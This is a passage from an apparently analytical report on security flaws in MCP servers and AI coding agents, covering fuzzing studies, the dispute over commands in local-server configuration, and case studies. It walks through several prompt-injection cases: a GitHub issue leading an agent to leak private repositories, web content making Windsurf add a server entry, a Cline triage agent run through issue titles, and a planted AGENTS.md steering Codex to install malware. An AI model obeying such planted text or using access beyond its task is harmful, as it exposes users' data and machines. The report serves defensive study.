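5. If the server is written in Python, ToFu records which files the tool opens, which processes it starts and which network addresses it contacts. For the file tool, it works out where each path really leads and reports a violation if that is outside the workspace.

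ToFu can't observe what happens inside JavaScript servers, so it checks their responses instead. If a tool accepts a value that it should have rejected, ToFu reports a candidate bug. For example, a tool for taking screenshots of web pages checked only that the address was well formed, so it also accepted the addresses of files on its own computer and returned pictures of their contents. The word "webpage" in the tool's description was the only indication that it should have rejected those addresses.

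For 326 of its 508 candidate bugs, ToFu detected the dangerous operation itself or found the hostile value unaltered in the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool accepted the hostile value. This is weaker evidence than an observed action, because a tool can report success without having done anything dangerous.

GPT-4.1 selects the checks but does not judge the results. Applying all 74 checks to every tool more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of the reports on newly flagged tools were false. This also revealed 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed, five of them because GPT-4.1 had chosen a Python-only check for a JavaScript server.

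Four of the servers interfered with the researchers' machine during testing. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit. Anyone repeating the test should run it in a sandbox, as the researchers did.

### From 13,875 records to 253 bugs

The servers came from MCPCorpus, a public dataset.

| Selection step | Left |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
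| Active server projects with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, without duplicates | 2,222 |
| Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| At least one recognisable tool | 1,404 |
| Installed correctly and listed its tools | 482 |
| Ran at least one tool call | 417 |
| Completed at least one call successfully | 273 |

Many servers were excluded near the end of the selection process because they needed a password or an outside service. The remaining 273 are fairly popular projects that do something useful without an account. Servers that manage company accounts or databases are probably underrepresented, although a flaw in one could do more damage. The 43% share of servers with bugs therefore does not apply to MCP servers in general.

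The count is also incomplete for these 273 servers. ToFu successfully ran about 1,500 of their 3,405 tools in each of three repeat runs. Of the 253 bugs, 22 appeared only in longer runs, after up to 70 minutes of testing a single tool. The researchers gave just 34 servers this extra time, so the others may well contain more bugs.

The 508 candidates came from 147 servers. The researchers reviewed them manually, rejecting 103 as harmless or intended behaviour and removing 152 duplicates. This left 253 bugs, which affect 343 tools because several tools can share the same faulty code.

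| Kind of bug | Number | What the faulty tool does |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Repeats markup from its input without making it harmless |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reads or writes files outside its folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Copies line breaks into a log, which allows forged entries |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Contacts an address it should refuse, such as one on an internal network |
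| Data leak | 5 | Reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call |
| Operating-system command injection | 3 | Lets input become part of a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Fails to clean up after a call |

The study is weak evidence for claims about code execution. Command injections make up about 1% of the bugs and affect at most three of the 273 servers. One of these injections is in mcp-server-commands, which, judging by its name, is meant to run commands. The study's guidelines rate command injection in such a server as low impact. Reflected output and log injection account for 68% of the bugs. Reflected output is mainly dangerous if a browser displays it, and a forged entry in a debugging log rarely matters. The study does not show that 43% of MCP servers let outsiders run code.

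The 64 path traversals are more worrying because a tool that can write outside its folder may be able to place a file where another program will run it, as the flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem server showed. The study counts reading and writing together, so it is unknown how many of the 64 could lead to code execution this way.

ToFu is also designed to ignore tools that run commands as their normal function. This makes sense in a search for bugs, but an attacker can use such tools without exploiting a bug. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found 687 tools that offered shell access without access controls among 640 servers on the public internet, and a count of command injections leaves all of them out.

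### Six analysers and little agreement

Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysers on the same servers.

| Analyser | Method | Servers flagged | Also flagged by ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToFu | Runs tools with hostile inputs | 118 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reviews each tool as a language model | 119 | 71 |
| CodeQL | Searches source code for known kinds of fault | 95 | 56 |
| ToolFuzz | Has an agent use the tools and looks for errors | 92 | 56 |
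| VIPER-MCP | Traces arguments to dangerous functions, then has an agent attempt an attack | 48 (11 confirmed) | 36 (7 confirmed) |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | Examines descriptions and compares them with the code | 46 | 23 |

Together, the six flagged 206 of the 273 servers. ToFu's number is not quite comparable with the rest because it counts only results confirmed by manual review, before which ToFu had flagged 147 servers.

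Much of the disagreement arises because the analysers look for different things. CodeQL raised 59 alerts on a server for Google Workspace, where ToFu found nothing. Its alerts there and on two similar servers included disabled certificate checks and the logging of variables with sensitive names. These may be worth fixing, but most are unrelated to tool arguments. Cisco's scanner produced 44 findings on a server for the content-management system Sitecore. Its text rules flag words for powerful functions, whether or not the code handles its inputs safely.

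ToFu's lack of findings for these two servers doesn't show that they are safe either, because only one tool in each ever completed a call. The rest needed a login. Claude Sonnet 5 found possible flaws in seven of the Sitecore tools, but ToFu could not confirm them or rule them out. About 63% of the servers that only other analysers flagged either did not start properly in ToFu's test environment or rejected every input before the tool's main code ran.

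The analysers also define misuse differently. VIPER-MCP's agent used a tool that runs AppleScript, Apple's automation language, to read a system file, and recorded an exploit. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times without an alert, since running scripts is the tool's purpose. On a server for the database software Directus, the results differed because the inputs did. VIPER-MCP's agent tried an ordinary public web address and confirmed no vulnerability, while ToFu tried hundreds of hostile values and found a server-side request forgery.

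The same analyser can produce different results from run to run. Three identical ToFu runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. A clean result from a single one-minute fuzzing run is therefore weak evidence that a server is safe.

### Why surveys of MCP servers differ so widely

A much larger survey arrived at a much lower figure. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six online catalogues in mid-2025 and identified 833 as vulnerable. Depending on the catalogue, this was between 1.2% and 4.4%. (These percentages apparently refer to about 31,000 entries from which their program could extract tools, so dividing 833 by 67,057 gives too low a rate.)

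Li and Gao used Semgrep, a program that matches code against rules, to search the source code for arguments that reach dangerous functions, such as those that run code or query a database. They kept the matches that occurred inside tools. This search would mostly exclude reflected output and log injection, which make up most of the ToFu results. ToFu found command injection in about 1% of servers, so the two studies may be fairly close on the flaws that lead most directly to code execution. The samples also differ, because the catalogues contain many obscure projects that fall below ToFu's minimum of ten stars.

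The two studies also used different standards of proof. When Li and Gao read the code of 41 flagged servers, they accepted a finding if an argument reached the dangerous function unchecked, and 37 servers met this standard. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepted a finding only if the harmful effect could be reproduced in an isolated virtual machine. In its sample of 100 servers, 27 of Semgrep's 141 reports met that standard. Part of the gap comes from differences in how the two teams filtered Semgrep's output, but a dangerous line of code is also often unreachable or harmless in context.

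Zha and colleagues developed their own analyser, SCAN-MCP, which produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers. They stress that this count does not measure how common vulnerabilities are. They reproduced 124 of the analyser's 150 reports in the sample (83%). The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, so applying that rate to all 27,123 reports would be risky.

Their study also covers flaws that arise only when an agent combines several tools from the same server. In one example, a server blocks certain commands but does not check the contents of scripts, and another of its tools can write scripts. The researchers confirmed 19 such flaws in nine of the 100 servers. When they called only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 attacks worked. ToFu tests tools one at a time, so it would miss all of these flaws. Both analysers would miss Cyata's attack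 on Anthropic's Git server because the attack used a file-writing tool from outside that server.

Other surveys mainly measured missing access controls. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official registry and found serious weaknesses in 11.1%, or about 7.6% after correcting for the scanner's errors. The most common problem, found in 9.6% of servers, was a network interface that anyone could use without logging in. Padilla, by contrast, found that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth sign-in, but tested only servers that were already reachable over the internet, whereas most servers in a registry may never be. Some of the 414 may also have used another form of login.

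The surveys' findings on tool poisoning differ widely. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), Hasan and colleagues found it in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers, and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. Li and Gao found suspicious descriptions in only 18 servers, most of them demonstrations. The two teams must have defined a poisoned description very differently.

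### Promises that the code does not keep

ToFu treats a tool's description as a statement of what its code should do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often descriptions match the code. The researchers' program prompts a language model to judge whether a tool's description fits its code, prompts it separately to look for inconsistencies, and uses a third prompt to settle any conflict. On 400 real tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, 96% of the mismatches the program flagged were real, and it found 97% of all mismatches.

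Applied to 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, the program found mismatches in 9.9% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Often the description simply promised too much. A tool that claims to forecast the weather but looks up exchange rates will fail at its task without endangering anyone. Other cases are more serious:

- A trading tool promised to ask for the user's approval before placing an order, but the code placed it immediately.
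- A database tool promised to run queries "safely", but ran any query it received.
- A tool that supposedly just saved generated code to a file also made the file executable.

The first of these is a reason for hosts to ask for approval themselves instead of relying on a server to do so. The last removes an obstacle that Cyata's researchers had to work around in the Git server.

The results also show that ToFu is limited by the quality of tool descriptions. About 11% of the tools had no description, so ToFu had only names and types to work from. If a description is wrong, ToFu may report a bug in code that does what its author intended. Correcting the description would then be enough, unless it promised an approval step that users relied on, in which case the code needs to change.

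Comparing tool definitions with a stored fingerprint would not reveal such mismatches. It may also cause frequent alerts, since Kraishan found that 51.1% of servers with several published versions had changed what they advertised between versions.

### The same missing check at Google and JPMorgan

In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to contact an address of their choice, often an internal system that they could not reach themselves. It accounts for only seven of the 253 ToFu bugs, but it has also affected large organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had fixed such flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher,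 had reported the flaws at all five.

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which checked the values it received. A web server can answer a request by redirecting the client to another address. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) explains that the toolbox followed such redirects without restriction and never checked which machine it contacted, so an acceptable-looking path could lead to an internal system. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. The fix compares the destination with lists of allowed and blocked addresses and guards against DNS rebinding. ToFu could not have tested this server, which is written in Go.

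JPMorgan's server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched pages. One checked the address against a list of approved sites, but the other fetched any address it was given. The bank had adapted the software from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so a review of the original would not have revealed this flaw.

Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code in common would all make this mistake, and regards the five fixes as confirmation. The fixes show that even organisations with experienced security staff make it, but not how common it is, because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine. Stanciuc reports that, according to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

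*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted to the internet's main standards body in June, partly blames the protocol, stating that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements". This is an overstatement, since the specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. However, it does not explain that validating a web address includes checking every redirect and the machine the address finally leads to.

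## The dispute over configuration that starts local servers

A client starts a local server by running a command from its own configuration, before the server can receive any tool arguments. On 15 April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells security products for software developers, called this step a critical flaw at the core of MCP, because many products let outsiders influence the configuration. Anthropic had already told the company that the behaviour was "expected".

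### A command in a configuration file

To connect an editor to the server behind `file_history`, the developer would add an entry like this to the editor's MCP configuration:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "history": {
      "command": "python",
      "args": ["history_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The client reads the entry and starts Python with that file as its argument. An attacker who controls the entry does not need the special characters used in command injection, because the entry determines which program runs.

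The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules for local connections cover message format and how a client shuts down a server, but they do not limit which command a client may run. According to the security company Cantina, the official Python development kit accepts the command as free text and runs it.

A client can only find out whether a program is an MCP server by starting it and waiting for a reply. If the command does something else, such as deleting a file, the client reports a failed connection after the file is already gone, so an error in the log doesn't mean that an attack failed. The technical part of OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* stresses that the command runs before the error appears.

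This is hardly a flaw on a developer's own computer, since anyone who can edit the entry can usually run programs there anyway. But when a web application lets users add servers through a form, the command runs on the application's machine with the application's rights, and a stranger may have entered it.

### Four ways to reach the configuration

The researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users enter their own server command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that they first suspected a LangChain component, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code. Their main announcement, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, describes four ways an outsider could exploit the behaviour.

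The most direct route is a product's web interface. LiteLLM is a gateway that connects a company's applications to many language models. When a logged-in user added a local server, LiteLLM ran whatever command the user had entered. In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer confirmed the flaw and named 1.83.7 as the first stable version with the fix (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026). LiteLLM now accepts only seven programs commonly used to start MCP servers, and only administrators can use two functions that test a server before saving it.

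The flaw in those two functions has its own identifier, CVE-2026-42271. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026), any valid key was enough to use them, even one with few other rights. On 8 June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, which is the best evidence in the dispute that the danger is more than theoretical.

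The record for the broader LiteLLM flaw is less reliable. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) did not appear until July. It lists version 1.18.10, although the fix came in 1.83.7. Its severity score of 9.8 is for an attack that needs no login, but LiteLLM and OX Security both say a login is required. It also lists no known exploitation, so a company that checked only this record would have missed the attacks on the trial functions.

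Other products had safeguards. Flowise, a program for assembling agents in a web interface, accepted only certain commands and removed special characters. OX Security bypassed these checks in one step by using an option in one of the permitted programs that runs other commands. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40933* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.1.0. Upsonic, a framework for building agents, had a similar list of permitted commands with the same weakness. Its developers warned users but did not change the function.

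Coding editors give attackers a third way in, because an agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the editor's MCP configuration. In Windsurf, a prompt injection in web content made the agent add an entry to that configuration, and the editor then started the new "server", without asking the user to approve either step. OX Security calls this attack zero-click, though in its demonstration the user first copied a prompt from the attacker's website. The flaw has a score of 8.0 (high) in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), while OX Security calls it critical.

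The researchers found the same weakness in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. The makers of these products do not count it as a vulnerability because the products ask for at least one approval before the file changes.

Finally, OX Security submitted a harmless test server to 11 directories where users look for MCP servers, and nine accepted it. This problem is separate from the other three because someone who installs a malicious server runs its author's code even if the configuration is what the user intended.

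| Route | Product | CVE | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Failed hardening | Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Fixed in 3.1.0, but researchers later found further bypasses |
| Failed hardening | Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning only, from 0.72.0 |
| Coding editor | Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No fixed version listed in April 2026 |
| Server directory | Nine of 11 directories | None | No software flaw to patch |

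The fourth category is different in OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, the longer technical list. It covers products whose web page offered only remote servers, although the code behind the page still accepted requests for local ones. This flaw affected DocsGPT and Letta, which have both fixed their hosted services. The advisory still lists version 0.15.0 of self-hosted DocsGPT as vulnerable and as the latest version.

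The announcement's table also mistakenly lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, which could mislead anyone checking their software against it. The correct number for Jaaz is CVE-2026-30616, as Tenable's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) and OX Security's own advisory show. CVE-2026-33224 probably belongs to Bisheng. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) also links it to Bisheng, but relies on press coverage, so it adds little confirmation.

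### How large the problem is

The announcement cites over 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post based on the full report, gives the exact number of public servers as 7,374. OX Security counted them with Shodan, a search engine for machines reachable over the internet. The figure of 200,000 vulnerable instances is an estimate.

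Even the counted figure may include machines on which an outsider's command would not run, because a Shodan search can show only that a machine runs a certain product and answers from the internet. OX Security reports that it ran commands on six live platforms.

The download figure is a poor measure of risk. It is probably the sum of three kits' downloads, which total 152 million. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic's Python kit accounts for 73 million, LiteLLM for 57 million and FastMCP for 22 million. The figure counts repeated installations by the same people, and installing LiteLLM or FastMCP can also download Anthropic's kit. A program that uses the kit is only vulnerable if outsiders can influence the command.

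VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents the estimate as fact in its title. Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team publishes an MCP server, considers the finding narrower than OX Security's headline suggests, because it concerns clients that start servers from untrusted input. That seems right. OX Security also has a commercial interest in a large number, since its announcement advertises new product features that detect this pattern. The individual flaws are better supported than the estimate, since LiteLLM and Flowise both changed their code in response.

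### Anthropic's position

OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic answered that starting a command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design does "represent a secure default". It held developers who build on the kit responsible for checking what they pass to it. ITPro quotes another reply, in which Anthropic rejected the report because the user can approve or deny the change to the file. That reason applies to the coding editors but not to a web application, where the attacker fills in the form.

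VentureBeat notes that Anthropic had said only the word "expected" on the record, and that the rest of its position came through OX Security. The Model Context Protocol's policy on vulnerability reports is consistent with that position. According to the policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the kit's local transport is not a sandbox. Anyone who wants to run local servers with fewer rights has to enforce that limit separately.

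Other companies gave similar answers. LangChain left the checking to application developers, much as it had for tool descriptions, and FastMCP said its kit starts a process by design. Google called Gemini CLI's behaviour a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. Some makers told OX Security that they run the commands in a sandbox. The researchers accept that this protects other users' data, but note that an attacker could still use the computing power, to mine cryptocurrency, for example.

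Anthropic's view has a good technical basis, because the kit receives text with no indication of whether it came from the developer's own file or a stranger's web request. Only the product has that information, so the product has to check whether the text can be trusted. Removing the kit's ability to run commands would also remove its support for local servers.

The phrase "secure default" is harder to defend, because the kit runs any command it receives unless the developer takes precautions. OX Security argues that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the danger. Its advisory lists CVE numbers for 12 products, which suggests that omitting precautions is at least an easy mistake to make.

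MCP Inspector, the protocol developers' own program for testing servers, had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-49596. The program has a web interface and a separate local program, called a proxy, that starts the servers. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests, so a website open in the developer's browser could make it run a command. The Model Context Protocol security guide now warns about this design in general. It states that the local transport "is not inherently vulnerable", but that a proxy that starts servers can turn a flaw in a web page into full control of the computer. The guide recommends sandboxing the processes that such a proxy starts and logging every use.

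OX Security lists MCP Inspector among five earlier findings that it says have the same root cause. That list is too broad because it includes CVE-2025-54994, the flaw in a server template's sample tool, which is unrelated to how a client starts the server.

### Why a list of allowed programs can fail

OX Security proposed four changes. The official kits would accept only commands from an allowlist, or only those in a fixed manifest, a file that states in advance how to start each server. Developers would have to switch on a setting before using commands from outside, and server directories would check identities more strictly. Anthropic declined all four proposals, according to flyingpenguin.

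An allowlist of program names would stop an attacker from directly starting most of the programs on a computer. It would also break servers that run as standalone programs under their own names. Since LiteLLM's fix, existing entries whose commands are not on the list no longer start until an administrator adds the program to it.

The larger problem is that the programs on such a list exist to run other code. LiteLLM's list includes Python, which runs any Python file, and npx, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages. An outsider who can choose the arguments can use a permitted program to do almost anything. Trail of Bits had found the same weakness in coding agents that approve "safe" commands by name. Restricting these functions to administrators therefore probably protects LiteLLM more than the list does.

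Security researchers found this repeatedly with Flowise. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes how the company's researchers, working independently of OX Security, used a permitted program for its normal purpose of fetching and running a package. Flowise was designed to let users start code of their choice, and the researchers emphasise that their method was "not a clever shell trick or a command-injection edge case".

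Flowise then began to check the arguments as well. In May 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) reported three more ways around its restrictions, which together let an attacker run commands. In August, GitLab's *CVE-2026-69263* (2026) reported a gap in the fix for an older flaw. The filter blocked certain options, but the program could also take the same setting from its environment, the values it receives when it starts. A reliable check would have to cover the program, every argument and every environment value.

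flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a competing gateway for agents, sees Flowise as proof that Anthropic is wrong to leave the checking to developers. It is awkward for both sides, because the filter that failed was an allowlist of the kind OX Security wants in the kits. A central list would at least mean that one team maintains it and that each correction reaches many products. But that team would face the same difficulty as the developers of Flowise. VentureBeat describes Anthropic's strongest counterargument in these terms: filtering would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

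### What manifests and a warning setting would change

A fixed manifest is a better idea because it can specify the whole command. In the technical version of OX Security's proposal, the developer writes the permitted commands in advance and the user only picks one. A user of the web form could choose "file history" from a menu but could not supply text for a program to interpret. This would have prevented the attacks on LiteLLM and Flowise, and the one on Windsurf too, provided the agent could not also edit the manifest.

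The drawback is that users could no longer connect any server they like, which is the purpose of a function like the one in Flowise. A developer who had just written a server would also have no manifest for it, so the kits would need an exception. A manifest signed by a known developer only shows who published a server. The developer could still be malicious, or the package could change later if the manifest doesn't fix its exact version.

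The proposed warning setting would be simpler to introduce but would not block anything once a developer switched it on. OX Security wants it to apply to commands that depend on a user's input. The kit can't detect which commands do, so it would have to require the setting for every command or rely on developers to use it correctly. If every program needs the setting, many developers will copy the line from an example without thinking. The setting would still help reviewers find the dangerous code.

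A change to the official kits would protect a dependent project only once that project installed the new version, and it would not help a product that starts processes with its own code. OX Security's claim that the change would protect every dependent project instantly is therefore too strong. Web applications can offer a fixed menu of servers now, without waiting for the kits to change. If users must supply their own servers, Obsidian Security's advice to Flowise is more useful than another filter. It recommends isolating each local server or turning the function off by default.

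### What has changed since the disclosure

After the first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise developers to use local connections with caution. flyingpenguin noted in April that this changed the documentation, not the code. The July specification did not adopt OX Security's proposals either. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no allowlist, manifest or warning setting for starting local servers. An individual kit could add such a check without waiting for the specification.

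The protocol has a consent rule that predates the dispute. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed it in July 2025 for clients that let users install a local server with one click. The client must show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous, and run nothing until the user agrees. Delimarsky acknowledged that users may still approve a malicious command and that attackers may make one look legitimate.

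This rule helps with links that install a server, but it wouldn't have protected LiteLLM, because the attacker was the one adding the server and would have agreed. It also doesn't clearly cover an agent that edits a configuration file, since nobody has clicked to install anything.

Further changes may come from the protocol's security group, whose work includes ways to verify a server's identity before a client uses it. Model Context Protocol mentions signed statements as one of the group's subjects, which is close to OX Security's idea of a manifest. Anthropic can't decide on such changes alone, because it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation a month before OX Security first wrote to the company.

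### Langflow

OX Security found that a visitor to Langflow, an IBM-owned program for building agents in a visual interface, could get a session token without logging in, add a local server and so run a command. Langflow's developers designed it for local use, but the researchers found 915 copies on the public internet. They reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and did not get a direct acknowledgement until 18 March.

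By August, IBM had published its own account of several flaws in Langflow's MCP features, a *Security Bulletin* that attributes them to weak checks on commands, configuration and access rights. One of them, CVE-2026-17625, lets a logged-in attacker run arbitrary commands. AhnLab, a South Korean security company, lists another command-execution flaw, CVE-2026-17623, in its *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* and tells users to install version 1.11.0 or later.

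AhnLab's list also includes CVE-2026-9077, which let an attacker bypass a restriction to connections from the same computer and create an MCP server configuration. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on more Langflow flaws again lists insufficient validation of MCP server configuration, along with weaknesses in other parts of the program that run code.

These descriptions resemble what OX Security reported in January, but its advisory still gives no CVE number for the Langflow flaw and lists all versions as affected. Users therefore can't tell from the advisory whether version 1.11.0 fixes the flaw.

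## Too much access in the GitHub, Cline and Codex cases

The flaws in Langflow and in Anthropic's Git server were coding mistakes that a developer can correct. But an agent can also cause serious harm through tools that work as intended, if it has permissions its task does not need. Three cases of this kind involve GitHub's MCP server, the coding agent Cline, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In each case, a stranger's text could mislead the agent, and the agent's permissions determined how much damage it could do.

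### One token for public and private code

Developers keep their code on GitHub in repositories that are either public or private. In most public repositories, anyone with an account can open an issue, for example to report a bug. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read these issues and the user's code, and propose changes to the code. The server needs a token to do this, which is a string of characters that authorises a program to act for a user.

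On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that a malicious issue in a public repository could make an agent leak data from private ones. The issue, which Willison (2025) quotes, read like a friendly suggestion to make the project's author better known, and asked for information about their other projects. The user had only asked the agent to look through the open issues, but it collected information from the private repositories and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could read it.

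This was a data leak, not remote code execution, because none of the attacker's code ran. A private repository may contain passwords for other systems, but using them would be a separate attack.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who found the problem, consider it an architectural issue rather than a flaw in the server's code. Like the email server in the tool-poisoning demonstration, the GitHub server was a confused deputy.

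To look through the issues, the agent needed to read one public repository and perhaps propose changes there, but the token also let it read the user's private repositories. Without that permission, the issue could still have misled the agent, but the agent would have had nothing private to leak. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advises users to limit an agent to the repositories it needs.

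Willison explains the leak as a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these would have prevented it. Access to private code was the only one the task did not need, since an agent that handles public issues and proposes fixes has to read what strangers write and publish text.

A broad token is convenient, since a developer with several projects only has to set it up once. Some tasks, such as copying a fix from a private repository to a public one, also require access to both. In those cases the user has to review what the agent does. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner think careful review would prevent the attack, but they suspect many users set their client to "always allow".

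In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check to the remote version of its server, partly to defend against prompt injection. The check looks for secrets such as access tokens in tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks any call that contains one, though users can usually override this. It addresses one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it would probably not have stopped Invariant Labs' attack, because a description of a private project has no distinctive format that a program can recognise, as many access tokens do.

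### A shell for sorting bug reports

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. In February 2026, an outsider published an unauthorised version of the command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to a different agent, which the company had set up to sort incoming issues.

Cline introduced this agent on 21 December 2025. It used Anthropic's Claude and ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, for a repository. Cline let any GitHub user trigger the agent by opening an issue, and gave the agent a tool for running shell commands. A stranger could therefore write an issue title that made the agent run commands on the machine running the workflow. Cline now calls such an arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

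The issue workflow had permission to read the repository and edit issues, but not to change the code. These permissions did not control access to the cache, where workflows store files so that later runs can start faster. The issue workflow shared a cache with the workflow that built a new release every night. Willison (2026) adds that both used the same cache entry for the outside packages that Cline depends on. An attacker with shell access could replace the stored files, and the nightly workflow, which had access to the secrets for publishing Cline, would then run the attacker's code.

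The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February, and then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also began to replace its publishing tokens, but for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. An npm management page showed no active tokens, so Cline believed it had finished.

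On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added command, which ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. Within about eight hours, Cline had published a corrected version and revoked the token. The intruder did not alter Cline's editor extensions or its source code.

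An outsider chose a command that then ran on users' computers. This is remote code execution even if, as Cline emphasises, the release contained no malicious code, and the outsider could have chosen a far more harmful command. Cline also emphasises that OpenClaw poses no security risk, which somewhat understates the risk, because OpenClaw is itself an agent and these users had not asked for it.

An incident in October 2026 shows what a less restrained intruder can do with the ability to publish. Someone uploaded a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension to the Cursor editor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the added code ran as soon as the extension loaded and tried to let the attacker log in to the user's computer. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. By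 2 November, neither company had explained how the upload happened, so there is no known link to a misled agent.

Cline does not say outright how the intruder obtained the npm token. It describes what an attacker could have done through the issue workflow, and it thanks Khan for identifying signs of an intrusion in the nightly workflows. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* includes a timeline that lists a series of test issues on 31 January and attributes them to the attacker. They came from an account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation. The intruder therefore probably came in through the issue-sorting agent. If the timeline is right, the attacker was testing the workflow before Khan published anything, so the disclosure did not draw the attacker's attention to it.

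An agent can sort issues without a shell, because it only has to read them and add labels or comments. If the agent had not had a shell, a malicious title could still have led to wrong labels or a misleading comment, but the agent could not have run commands that reached the cache.

Separate caches would also have protected the release workflow, and a publishing credential that expired quickly would have been useless to the intruder on 17 February. Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use a cache, and Cline no longer has long-lived npm tokens. When it replaces a credential, it now also tests whether the old one still works.

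### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Developers often put a text file, `AGENTS.md`, in a project folder to give coding agents instructions, such as how to run the tests. Codex reads this file before it starts work and follows the instructions. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious `AGENTS.md` in a customer's Downloads folder. Codex had been following the file and was about to install a package known to contain malware. The company, which monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

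Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security demonstrated that a web page can save a file with this name to the Downloads folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and only showed a notification, while Brave asked the user first. The file has no effect until someone starts an agent in that folder. Codex also follows the file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*).

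Forever Security reports that Codex ran the outside code in more than 90% of its tests of the attack. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The figure covers only cases where the user has already started Codex in a folder containing the file, so it does not measure how often such attacks succeed in practice. The file was about 13 KB and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Markovic notes that this helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package.

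It is unclear how common the risky situation is. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. The share of developers who do this could be much smaller, because its customers are companies and a single employee may be enough for a company to count. It is also unclear what harm this package would have done. David reports that the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows computers, but the planted file installed the package with a program that is part of macOS.

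### Why changed settings last

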